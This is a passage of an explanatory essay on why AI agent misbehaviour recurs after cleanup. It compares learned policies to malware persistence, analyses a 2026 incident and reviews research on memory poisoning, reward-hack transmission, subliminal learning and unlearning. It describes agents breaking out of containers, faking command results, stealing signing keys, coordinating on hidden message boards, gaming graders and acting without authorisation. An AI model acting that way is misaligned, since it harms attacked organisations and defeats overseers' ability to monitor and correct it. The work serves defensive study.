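The second kind of counterexample, from Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, is a fragile glass in protective packing. The packing doesn't change the structure of the glass, but it blocks the process by which a blow would break it. Johnston called this a mask, and Bird called it an antidote, after the kind of drug that saves someone from a poison without altering the poison. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, says that a fink removes the causal basis of a disposition, while an antidote disturbs the other conditions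 that the disposition needs in order to show. His example is an irascible man who considers anger a sin. If the man takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid whenever someone provokes him, his irascibility is finkish. If he bites his tongue instead, he is as irascible as before and has used something like an antidote.

An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so finks should be uncommon. One would arise if a service switched to a different model whenever it detected an impossible task. Most safeguards that act during a run, including prompts, monitors and approval steps, leave the weights unchanged, so they are masks. Good behavior under those safeguards is evidence that they work, but much weaker evidence of what the model would do without them.

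After an incident, people tend to confuse four actions that are easy to tell apart in the case of a glass. Sweeping up the pieces of the last broken glass removes a trace. Storing the next glass where nothing will hit it removes a trigger. Packing it masks its fragility. Making the glass itself less fragile requires altering its structure, as glassblowers do when they anneal a new joint (Lewis's example). In OpenAI's case, the corresponding actions would be deleting the messages, dropping the unsolved exercises, running the model with a stricter prompt, and retraining it. Like annealing, retraining may reduce the disposition without eliminating it.

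Removing a trigger is also masking in the broad sense, because it leaves the disposition in place. It can fail in its own way, because the disposition may have other triggers. Philosophers call such dispositions "multi-track", an idea they trace to Ryle. A fragile glass, for example, may also break when someone twists or shakes it. OpenAI describes an agent that was going to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because it recognized that it had no authorization. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead. The trigger was the other agent's message, which a review of the exercises alone would not have found.

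A glass can also be more or less fragile, which a plain conditional can't express. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman therefore proposed that an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible C-cases. This account fits a policy well because a policy consists of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a proportion is hard to define when there are infinitely many cases of unequal importance. The same difficulty affects the 1 in 10,000 figure, which means little without a specified mix of tasks, tools and reasoning budgets.

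### A burglar with amnesia and a man with a notebook

Suppose a burglar loses all memory of his crimes, and the police confiscate his tools. He still wants other people's money, notices open windows and knows how to force a lock, so he will probably burgle again. He may take longer and choose different houses, because he no longer remembers which ones had a safe. All four steps of the argument apply to him. If he had burgled only to pay off a debt that has since been paid, the third step would fail even though he hasn't changed, because the situation that motivated him won't recur.

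Now imagine a man who only follows the instructions in his notebook, and those instructions are to commit burglaries. If someone burns the notebook, the burglaries stop. It would be a mistake to infer from his record that he was a born burglar, because he has no leaning toward burglary in particular. Philosophers call something like the notebook a mimicker, because it produces the behavior we would expect from a disposition that isn't there. In an example from Lewis, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it breaks whenever someone strikes it because a man who hates the sound of styrofoam tears it apart.

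He is still disposed to obey notebooks, though, and a new one with the same instructions would make him behave the same way again. If a stranger wrote the old one, burning it and keeping strangers away should be enough. But if the man wrote it himself, starting from blank pages, he is much like the burglar with amnesia, and replacing it with a blank one will only delay the behavior.

The July board involved agents of both kinds. Its founder started from an empty server, with no instructions there to follow. Most of the other 1,200 or so agents found instructions and requests that someone else had written. Wiping the board removes those messages, which stops the second group only until another agent starts a new board.

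Training might also affect agents that join a board differently from agents that start one. OpenAI found that its agents were not discerning enough about whom they worked with, and it is building training environments that teach them to distrust unauthorized instructions. If this works, fewer agents should join a board, but it would not by itself stop an agent from starting one, because an agent can do that without instructions from anyone. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for recognizing a broken task and stopping, which more closely addresses the problem of agents starting boards.

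### Does the behavior belong to the whole system?

A file of weights produces behavior only when it is run with a prompt, tools, a task and somewhere to act. One could therefore object that the behavior belongs to the whole system, and that changing the surroundings is as real a fix as changing the weights.

Some philosophers of dispositions would agree. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple conditional by arguing that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, not when simply struck. Lewis also allowed that a disposition can belong to a two-part system. If he would see yellow on encountering a certain disc, we can attribute the disposition to him, to the disc or to the pair, and in ordinary cases the choice makes no difference.

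The best evidence for the objection is the more than hundredfold drop in infrastructure compromise under OpenAI's production prompt and scaffolding. OpenAI describes this result inconsistently. In its shorter account and one passage of the technical report, it attributes the drop to ChatGPT's prompt and scaffolding. In a later passage of the report, it gives a rate below 1% of the baseline and names Codex, its coding agent. These could be two experiments or one experiment with the wrong label. OpenAI calls the Codex result preliminary and doesn't say which model it tested, how many runs it made or what the baseline rate was. It also says only that the rate "can" drop this far, which may describe the best case.

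A reduction that large would still be useful. If the same factor applied to starting boards, which OpenAI did not measure, a 1 in 10,000 chance per run would become 1 in a million, and the probability of at least one board in 20,000 runs would fall from 86% to 2%. Over two million runs, the probability would return to 86%.

The objection is right about a system whose parts stay together. If a company only runs a model inside its production scaffolding, what matters is how often the behavior occurs there, and the change is just as effective if it is called a mask. But companies also run the same weights in other settings. Customers use GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's full safeguards, while the copies in the July evaluations ran with reduced safeguards.

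Lewis describes a sorcerer who watches over one glass from a production line and will cast a spell to save it if anyone strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of the others, so Lewis concludes that it is just as fragile, although it would not break. Copies of a model's weights are also exact duplicates, and a safeguard around one copy does not protect the rest. A responder who credits the safeguard's effect to the model itself may pass an unprotected copy as safe.

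Bird explains why "poisonous" cannot be defined by ruling out antidotes in general. Suppose a man has taken dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic, and then dies from a cobra bite. If "poisonous" meant "deadly to someone who has taken no antidote to any poison", calling the venom poisonous could not explain his death, because he had taken an antidote. Nor could anybody list every antidote in advance. Describing a model as disposed to attack servers only when nothing would prevent it has the same problem. A prompt that keeps an agent off a package server may do nothing about its posts on a public wiki, so a claim of safety has to specify which safeguard works against which behavior.

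The agent also has to be unable to change its surroundings. Wijk and colleagues found that some of the July agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands, which let them appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked commands or results of this general kind. All the cases the investigators noticed were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

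## How malicious software survives cleaning

Malicious software was returning after cleanups long before AI agents existed. When an infection returns, responders usually look for something the cleanup missed or a weakness it left open. Both causes explain parts of what happened in July 2026, but neither explains why a model would produce the same behavior again on a new machine.

### Three ways an infection returns

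The US nonprofit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of intruders' methods. One of its categories is persistence, which MITRE's *Persistence* defines as the techniques adversaries use to keep their access through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. An example is a startup entry, a setting that makes the computer run a program whenever it turns on. If a responder stops the program but leaves the entry and the file it points to, the infection returns after the next restart.

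OpenAI's agents built something similar inside Hugging Face. The technology firm noze describes it in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own report. On July 11, agents gained full control of one machine and then set up a "self-respawning" fleet of programs across eleven machines. Stopping one copy of such a program does little good, because the system soon starts another.

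Malicious software can also survive in a part of the computer that the responder doesn't wipe. Before the operating system loads, a computer runs firmware, which is software stored in a chip on its main circuit board. *LoJax*, a white paper from the Slovak security company ESET, describes an implant that the hacking group Sednit placed in this chip. When an infected computer started, the implant put a second malicious program on the disk, and Windows then ran it. Reinstalling Windows or replacing the hard drive removed only the second program, and the implant put it back at the next start. ESET confirmed at least one successful installation and believed this was the first attack of its kind found outside a laboratory. According to The Hacker News (2018), the only way to remove the implant was to overwrite the firmware with a legitimate version.

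Mirai, which spread across the internet in 2016, got into cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a short list of factory usernames and passwords. It ran only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it completely. But the password was still the same, and other infected devices were constantly searching for new targets, so the device could be infected again. If 200,000 infected devices each tried 100 addresses a second, together they could try all 4.3 billion IPv4 internet addresses in about three and a half minutes. In October 2016, the US government told owners to disconnect the device, restart it, change the password and only then reconnect it. On some devices, the manufacturer had fixed the password in the firmware, so owners could not change it.

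### What a rebuild takes for granted

Responders often can't be sure they have found every startup entry, so they replace the whole system with a saved copy they know to be good, called a clean image. This works if the image can be trusted and the source of the attack is outside it. The three kinds of infection differ in which of these conditions they break.

A startup entry survives a rebuild only if it is in the image used for the rebuild. It can get there if someone saved the image after the intrusion began, or if the intruder could tamper with the image. OpenAI reports that, starting on July 9, agents tricked its package server into storing their own container image under the name of a trusted one. If OpenAI had then created or restarted a container under that name, the container could have run the agents' code automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any container did. The agents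 were trying to complete a hacking exercise, not to survive a cleanup, but a responder who rebuilt from that image would have reinstalled their code.

LoJax can reinfect a computer rebuilt from a clean image because it is stored elsewhere in the computer, where the rebuild doesn't reach. Mirai attacks from outside the device, and a restarted camera contains no malicious code. However, the camera's image includes the password that let Mirai in, so the rebuild restores that weakness. An image can therefore be free of malicious software and still be unsafe to put back online.

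### Hugging Face's cleanup

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) traces an intrusion into its systems to a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. The intruder then took control of machines, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters. Hugging Face closed both weaknesses, removed the intruder's footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution and tightened controls on its clusters.

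There was good reason to replace credentials as a precaution. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the encoding. Replacing only the credentials found in the plain search would have left the rest usable. The agents had also obtained a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, the temporary passes that its systems accept from one another. Anyone with that key could make new passes, so canceling the stolen ones would not have been enough.

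Hugging Face also replaced machines without knowing for sure that they were infected. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organization SANS, reports that the team rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agents had scattered code from their hacking exercises across the systems, and responders could not tell it apart from real rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep in a system. Lee co-wrote an industry report on the incident, and the Hugging Face team reviewed it.

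When the evidence is this confusing, rebuilding the machine is usually the better choice, because an unnecessary rebuild wastes some time, while trusting an infected machine can let the intruder back in. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, likewise advises responders to prefer restoring from known-good images over reconstructing attack steps that an AI agent may have partly hallucinated.

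The images also needed checking because the agents had obtained permission to change Hugging Face's source code. According to noze, the published container images and packages matched their expected digests, which are fingerprints computed from a file's contents, and a review found no unauthorized changes to the code. OpenAI, however, reports that agents modified a private code repository on July 13 and opened a draft pull request, but that the branch was deleted and nothing was merged or released. The two accounts are compatible if the review covered only the code that remained afterward.

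### Why the attack stopped

Hugging Face's security team ended only what was left of the attack. The last action in the company's records came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the team had cut off network access. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents on the message board, including the attack's most important coordinators, had already stopped running at the same moment, around 01:30 on July 12. The agents had not been discussing any shared deadline, so the investigators think an outside process probably killed them. The remaining agents had also found little at Hugging Face that would help them fool the exercises' scorer.

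noze's daily counts fit this account fairly well. The number of recorded actions fell from 7,677 on July 11 to 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. Still, there were slightly more actions on July 12 than on July 9, the first day of the attack, so the loss of the coordinators weakened the operation without stopping it.

Some of the remaining agents noticed that they had lost access. One found that a token for an outside code-hosting service had expired and considered making a new one, then decided to wait. Another thought the errors might mean the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover. They could no longer do what they had been doing, but these transcripts contain no sign that they had decided to stop.

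Hugging Face could do nothing about the policy behind the attack because the weights were on OpenAI's computers. On July 16, Hugging Face still did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone could download. On July 19, OpenAI's agents took full control of a machine in the company's own research environment by adapting a published attack on a recent Linux flaw. OpenAI did not block ExploitGym until July 20.

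For about a week, Hugging Face had shut the agents out while similar agents were still active elsewhere. That week is little evidence of how well its repairs would have held against a determined second attempt, because the agents' interest in Hugging Face had already faded.

The source of the attack was outside Hugging Face's images, so Hugging Face could protect itself by closing the ways in. OpenAI was in a different position because it was running the source.

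### When the trusted copy is the source

After an agent misbehaves, its operator can create new containers, issue new credentials and load the weights from a protected copy. The weights serve as the clean image, but they also store the learned behavior, so each rebuild reinstalls it.

Checking the digest of a model's weights does not help, because a match shows only that nobody has tampered with them since training. The operator would still restart the same policy that misbehaved. Matching digests were reassuring for Hugging Face's published images because the expected images were harmless.

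LoJax sits in a computer's firmware, and a model's weights likewise lie beneath the layers that a rebuild replaces. The owner of an infected computer can overwrite the firmware with the manufacturer's clean version, but a model's developer may have no clean version to restore, because earlier checkpoints can contain the same behavior. Mirai is a closer comparison in one respect, because the weakness it exploited was part of the camera's own image and returned with every restart. But another machine had to infect the camera again, whereas a model can repeat a learned behavior without an outside attacker.

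The software industry has repaired bad trusted images before. In 2020, intruders added malicious code to updates for Orion, network management software from the company SolarWinds, and thousands of customers installed the updates because they trusted the supplier. SolarWinds could remove the added code and build the product again. A learned behavior usually has no added code to remove. The nearest thing to a model's source code is its training data, tasks and graders, and running the same training again would probably produce a similar policy. The right place for a repair is still the process that made the image, which for a model is training.

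OpenAI eventually handled the weights much as a security laboratory handles a dangerous sample. It moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. These steps keep the policy from acting, but they don't make it safe to run.

### Where the comparison with malware fails

The LoJax implant was a separate piece of software stored in a chip, so investigators could copy it out and compare the firmware with the manufacturer's version. A model's weights need not contain a separate piece like that. No known block of numbers holds the tendency to start message boards, and the same weights that produce it also produce the model's useful work. Someone can deliberately train a hidden trigger into a model, which would be more like an implant. But Wijk and colleagues understood the main model in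 the July attack to be an ordinary research model, not one built to demonstrate dangerous behavior.

Malicious software usually has to hide, because responders will remove it if they find it. A learned policy can last without hiding, because the operator keeps it and reloads it on purpose. The agents' July messages, for example, were in plain view on the server. Some agents did try to falsify records of their actions, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer, never people.

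A capable agent also doesn't always need to leave itself a way back. Intruders install footholds because breaking in a second time may be difficult. Between June 26 and July 13, OpenAI's agents exploited at least four different flaws in Artifactory, including one that gave them internet access again two days after the rebuild. OpenAI notes that the agents that recovered a signing key on July 19 did not need a persistent implant, because they could make new administrator credentials at any time. They did depend on a stored artifact, the key itself. Therefore, even when a thorough search provides good evidence that a machine has no footholds, it provides poor evidence about whether the agents will return.

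When an agent's deleted files come back, they may not look the same. Security tools recognize known threats partly by signatures, such as a file's digest or a distinctive string of text. Malware authors already evade signatures by changing their code, but a new version typically reuses much of the old one, while an agent can work out a different method from scratch.

A signature can work very well for one episode and fail on the next. On the main July message board, for example, agents began their messages with "zz". About 1.2 million of the roughly 20 million entries from that part of the server started with those letters, and when the investigators and an OpenAI researcher examined the rest, they saw nothing that looked like deliberate communication. Some agents in July communicated another way, by requesting web pages with made-up names, which the server then stored for others to see.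 But OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the messages that agents passed through Artifactory in that period. A search for "zz" would have missed the first note in May, which was a plain sentence in a file.

Two alerts led OpenAI to its agents. Network scanning set off the one on June 27, and unusual requests to the identity and permissions system set off the one on July 19. Because such alerts do not depend on the form of the messages, they have a better chance of catching an unfamiliar method, but only once an agent does something conspicuous. The June alert came more than six weeks after the first note, and the July alert came 11 days after agents had started the new boards.

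## When stored files and outputs do carry the behavior

On July 19, 2026, agents running on another of OpenAI's internal models regained administrator access to Artifactory using a signing key and other material that earlier agents had left in its cache. According to OpenAI's log, agents stole a signing key from the server on July 13, so this was probably the same key. The July 19 agents then took control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and obtained tokens for the service that held its secrets.

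This is stored persistence. A signing key is a long random number, and no agent can work one out by reasoning, however capable it is. A policy can include a habit of searching caches for keys, but the key itself had to come from what earlier agents left. If OpenAI had replaced the key on July 18, the leftovers would have been worthless to any model that found them. (Deleting the cached copy might not have been enough, because agents had also sent a signing key to an outside site.)

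The founder of the July 8 message board could get the idea from what it saw on a newly built server, so the board did not need stored files or outputs to carry the behavior. This is why the board's return suggests that the behavior was regenerated.

OpenAI says that the July 19 model came from the same family as Astra, the model it planned to release next, but had different post-training from Astra. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior. OpenAI doesn't say how much training the July 19 model shared with the model behind the message board, so both may have learned to search for leftovers.

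### How memory carries a belief into the next session

Long-term memory is a more ordinary way for stored text to change what an agent does. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the loop in common memory systems. When new messages arrive, the software searches for related memories and shows the model both. The model then writes new memories, such as facts or a summary of the session, and later searches bring those into new prompts.

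This can go wrong without an attacker. In an example from *ConsistencyGate* (2026), a model records that Alice graduated in 2015 when the conversation gave the year as 2012. The wrong entry is as relevant and recent as the right one would have been, so searches keep returning it, and later answers repeat the mistake. The model's weights haven't changed, and without the entry nothing would lead the model to favor 2015.

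Memory can also carry a planted instruction. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an attacker who adds payment details to a supplier's document and marks them as valid only until June 30. The agent saves the details without the date, and in July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The harmful content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it caused the harmful action in a later task.

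Even a routine request can lead an agent to save misleading content that affects later sessions. In tests for *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), a user ended a session by asking the agent to save everything important. With web search off, misleading content from that session influenced the agent's answers in a new session 42.2% of the time on average.

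In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 1,227 cases on ten models, with and without planted records in the agent's memory. The models gave the correct response in 91% to 97% of cases without the planted records, and the response the attacker wanted in 55% to 67% of cases with them. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the memory, and deleting the planted records should undo it.

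But a responder has to find those records first, and they can be easy to miss. In some of the cases that Gao and colleagues built, the harmful content was spread over several records that each looked harmless, and in others it had no effect until a particular kind of task came up. Chen and colleagues tested whether an agent could repair its own memory after a neutral request that didn't identify the bad entry. The agent removed the harmful content and kept everything it was supposed to keep in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. Some of the failures may be cases where it deleted too much. Switching from the agent's built-in memory to another system changed this rate by as much as 41 percentage points.

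Memories also produce more memories. In one run for *Forget the Lineage*, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. If someone deletes the original message, a fact or summary based on it can remain, and one version of the memory system mem0 copied the text of deleted memories into a history table. The agent can already read a summary, while a history table or backup matters only if something puts its contents back where the agent can read them. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), such copies can make contamination reappear after an apparent cleanup. A responder who deletes the obvious entry and sees the behavior return may wrongly blame the model's weights.

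### Reward hacking that passes between coding agents

Agents can also pick up a behavior from each other's work. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first created agents that cheat. They trained small open models on invented documents that described a testing environment and ways to cheat its tests. After ordinary instruction training, they trained the models with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, using a grader that could be fooled. The models learned to fool it, for example by adding a settings file that reported failed tests as passed.

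Hu and colleagues then gave some of this code to 14 other models that had not had this training. Each model saw three, five or ten submissions that had passed the weak grader on other problems, then wrote its own solution to a new problem. The researchers counted a solution as a confirmed hack only if it contained a known cheating method, passed the weak grader and failed a strict one. They inspected 400 of the solutions that met all three criteria by hand, and all 400 were hacks.

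They also tested two other routes. In one, the cheating model wrote a plan for the target to carry out. In the other, both models recorded their solutions and grades in a shared memory over 12 rounds. The table gives the share of hacks for some targets when the source was a cheating version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

| Target model | Ten submissions from the cheating model | Ten submissions from a control model | Plan from the cheating model | Plan from a clean model | Memory shared with the cheating model |
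| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 1.0% | 10.4% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 2.1% | 19.4% | 1.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 0% | 24.3% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 40.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

The control model had read the invented documents but had not been trained with reinforcement learning. For plans, the figures are the share of problems on which the target hacked at least once, when both planner and coder could revise after a failure. The controls replaced the cheating material with ordinary material, which is slightly different from emptying a shared memory. Still, the rates fell almost to zero, so the targets' hacking depended on what they had read, and deleting the shared code would probably have stopped it.

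Deleting the stored material would not have stopped the source model, which cheated under an ordinary prompt with no examples to copy. In this experiment, the source model therefore regenerates the hack from its weights, while the target models repeat it because of stored material.

GPT-5.5 almost never copied a hack on its first attempt. But when it had seen ten of the Qwen model's submissions and its first attempt failed, it hacked in 24.9% of cases after seeing the test results. That rate varied a lot between repetitions, but it suggests that testing only first attempts can miss a weakness.

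Hu and colleagues also tested chains, in which each agent saw only the submissions of the one before it. On hard problems, hacking sometimes continued after the original cheating model had left. Suppose that a small fraction x of the passing submissions are hacks and that each agent sees k of them. The chance that it sees a hack is then about kx. If an agent that sees one hack copies it with probability θ, and an agent that sees none passes the tests with probability u, the fraction of hacks among the next agent's passing submissions is about

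x′ ≈ (kθ / u) · x

Hacks spread if kθ/u is above 1 and die out if it is below 1, where u is the share of problems agents pass without hacking. With illustrative values of k = 5 and θ = 10%, the factor is 1.25 if agents pass 40% of problems without hacking, and hacks that start at 1% of submissions reach 3.8% after six steps. If agents pass 80%, the factor is 0.625, and hacks fall to 0.06% after six steps. So a cleanup that misses a few files may be good enough when agents can mostly solve their tasks, but on very hard tasks the same files could refill the store with hacks. The formula assumes that agents see a random selection of submissions, and it only works while hacks are rare.

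The copied code also caused more hacking as agents passed it on. Code from a cheating version of Gemma-3-12B led Qwen3-235B to hack in 15.6% of its solutions. After six Gemini 3.1 Pro agents had passed the hack along, code from the last one raised that rate to 87.1%. Later agents hid the trick inside more normal code and added comments that justified it. Nobody trained any of these agents further, so an artifact can become more dangerous while every policy involved stays the same.

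### How outputs become weights

An agent's stored outputs can pass on a learned behavior when a developer trains another model on them. Developers often do this, because transcripts from a capable model (the teacher) are a cheap way to train another (the student). If the transcripts show agents setting up message boards, the student can learn to do the same by imitation. An obvious precaution is to remove those transcripts and keep the rest.

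That may not be enough because of an effect called subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it sometimes becomes much more likely to name the cat when asked for its favorite animal.

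Cloud and colleagues offered an explanation for how a trait transfers between a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Let Δ be the small change that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. In the simplest case, one training step toward the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this change and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. So if the student's weights change at all, they move partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about. If the two models start from different weights, this argument gives no reason to expect a trait to transfer.

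Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested the effect on agents. They trained a teacher model to delete things and had it write 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as listing directories. They used 25 search patterns to discard every plan that mentioned deletion, then trained a student model on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, such as deciding what to do about a suspicious file, the student's first real action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training.

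Part of that gap is unrelated to deletion and comes from the teacher's very short plans, which led students that copied the style to commit to an action sooner. A control student, whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions in the same format, still chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time. In a simulation that carried out the agents' actions, 33.9% of the student's runs ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the untrained model. Three students trained in the same way also had very different destructive rates on the ambiguous tasks (8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%).

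More careful filtering did not help. An AI auditor found only one more suspicious plan among 1,200, and removing it did not lower the average rate. Dang and colleagues suggest that the filter itself might pass on information, because it determines which tasks remain in the training data. Reading each remaining plan would not reveal that. A small number of remaining plans may also be enough to pass on the behavior, since the student with the highest rate had trained on only 64.

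#### When a trait transfers

The most important condition for passing on a behavior through outputs is that the two models have related base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for animals did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models through number lists. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a Qwen student got better at counting letters after learning from a teacher built on the same model. In one version of the experiment, its accuracy rose from about 27% to 59.8%. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, stayed at its original accuracy of just under 10%.

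However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Dang and colleagues also saw some transfer from Llama to Qwen, though one of their three students ended up below its baseline.

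The training method also matters, but studies disagree on how. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of just a small add-on (LoRA). Tang and colleagues did see transfer when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect mostly disappeared when the prompt changed. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to its original 8.9%.

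It is less clear whether a disposition with a narrow trigger would transfer. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to destroy things only after a certain phrase, and its students did not inherit this, possibly because the teacher had learned it weakly. In *Beyond Owls*, students did inherit backdoors, which are hidden behaviors with a trigger. A tendency to start message boards when a task is impossible falls somewhere between these cases, and nobody has tested whether it transfers.

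#### What deleting outputs can prevent

Companies often build their next model from a relative of the last one, and transfer is strongest between related models. After an incident, it therefore makes sense to keep everything the affected model wrote out of training, including transcripts that look harmless, though the company can still keep sealed copies for investigators. In the study by Dang and colleagues, plans that passed a filter for bad content still transmitted the teacher's tendency. A record of which model wrote each item would therefore be more useful than the stronger filtering OpenAI intends to apply to AI-written training data.

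Deleting outputs doesn't help when a student learns directly from a running teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next word, so there are no teacher transcripts to delete. Tang and colleagues found that transfer by this method was not consistently better when the teacher and student were built on the same model. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. To prevent this kind of transfer, a developer has to stop using the affected model as a teacher. OpenAI says it will run alignment evaluations on the models it uses as teachers, even if it never releases them.

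### Telling the two routes apart

The surest way to tell whether the policy or the stored state carries the behavior is to test each policy, old and new, with the old state and a clean one, as described earlier, but responders usually have to make a first guess from logs.

| Evidence | Suggests stored persistence | Suggests regeneration | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information the agent used | It includes something a fresh agent could not work out, such as a key | The agent could get all of it from the task and its tools | Training can put specific facts, such as a web address, into the weights |
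| What the agent read beforehand | It opened the leftover file or memory first | It acted before it found any leftovers | Software may load memories without a separate log entry |
| Form of the behavior | It repeats earlier wording or code | It takes a new form | Agents adapt what they copy, and fresh copies of one policy can write alike |
| Which agents show it | Unrelated models that can read the same store | Copies of one model with no store in common | Related models may have learned the same habit |
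| Effect of deletion | The rate drops and stays down | The behavior returns although nobody restored anything | A hidden copy may remain, or there may have been too few runs to see a rare behavior |

On July 19, the key met the first two criteria for stored persistence. The July 8 board fits regeneration on most of these criteria, although its form may have changed only because of OpenAI's new restrictions.

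Both routes can also operate at once, each renewing the other. An agent leaves a note because its policy makes that likely, and other agents find the note and use it. If this happens in training and helps them score well, the update makes all later copies more likely to leave notes. This may have happened at OpenAI between May and July, when the company was training its internal model and the first board was still up. The same could happen with the coding agents. Hu and colleagues did not train their targets, but the copied hacks passed the weak grader, so a developer who rewarded those passes in training would teach the agents to use the hacks.

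In such a loop, a partial cleanup only delays the behavior's return. If a developer deletes the notes but keeps the weights, agents will eventually write new ones. If the developer replaces the weights but trains the new model on the old transcripts, or lets it earn rewards in an environment where the old notes remain, the new model can learn the behavior again. The developer has to pause training, clear the stored material and deal with the weights before resuming.

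## What relearning shows about machine unlearning

Removing a learned behavior from a model's weights usually means training the model further. Researchers have studied machine unlearning, which aims to remove one thing from a model and keep the rest, since about 2015. Their results are mostly discouraging. A model can stop giving an answer after unlearning and then give it again after a little more training, even if that training never mentions the answer.

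### Forget sets, retain sets and the ideal result

Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove the influence of chosen training data. It began as a privacy technique for people who wanted their records removed from a model. The developer chooses a forget set, which is the material whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is material whose effects should be kept. Ideally, the result is the model that the same training would have produced without the forget set. Retraining from scratch achieves this exactly but takes about as much computation as the original training, so most methods approximate it with a short extra round of training.

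This definition works well for a list of known records but less well for a capability, because nobody can list every training document that contributed to it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, point out that the forget set then contains only examples of the unwanted capability. A developer who wanted to remove a habit of starting message boards would have the same problem.

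*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal more strictly. In its example, a model learns the year the World Health Organization was founded, which is 1948 but could have been 1949. After successful unlearning, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which of the two years the model had learned. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure and I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. A model that replies "I don't know" can still fall far short of this standard.

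### How gradient ascent works

For each word in a text, a language model's loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. Ordinary training changes the weights to lower the loss. Gradient ascent instead makes repeated small changes to the weights that raise the loss on the forget set, the passages the model is meant to unlearn. The probability of the forbidden answer falls until the model stops giving it.

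Because −log p has no upper limit, too much gradient ascent wrecks the model. Developers therefore often use a version called gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the retain set. It minimizes

−L_forget + α · L_retain

where the two L terms are the losses on the two sets and α sets how strongly the training protects the retained material.

Both versions reward the model for not producing the answer, wherever the fact is stored. A toy model shows why hiding a fact can be much easier than erasing it. Suppose the strength of answer i is g · sᵢ, where sᵢ is the stored fact and g is a gate that all n facts share. To lower the total strength, gradient steps reduce each sᵢ at a rate of g and the gate at a rate of s₁ + … + sₙ. If every value starts at 1 and there are 785 facts, the gate initially shrinks 785 times as fast as each stored fact. When the gate reaches zero, each sᵢ has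 fallen by only about 0.06%. The model then produces none of the answers, but anything that reopens the gate will bring them all back.

Real networks don't have a single gate like this, but if many forgotten answers depend on a shared part of the network, gradient ascent will tend to change that part most.

### How representation misdirection works

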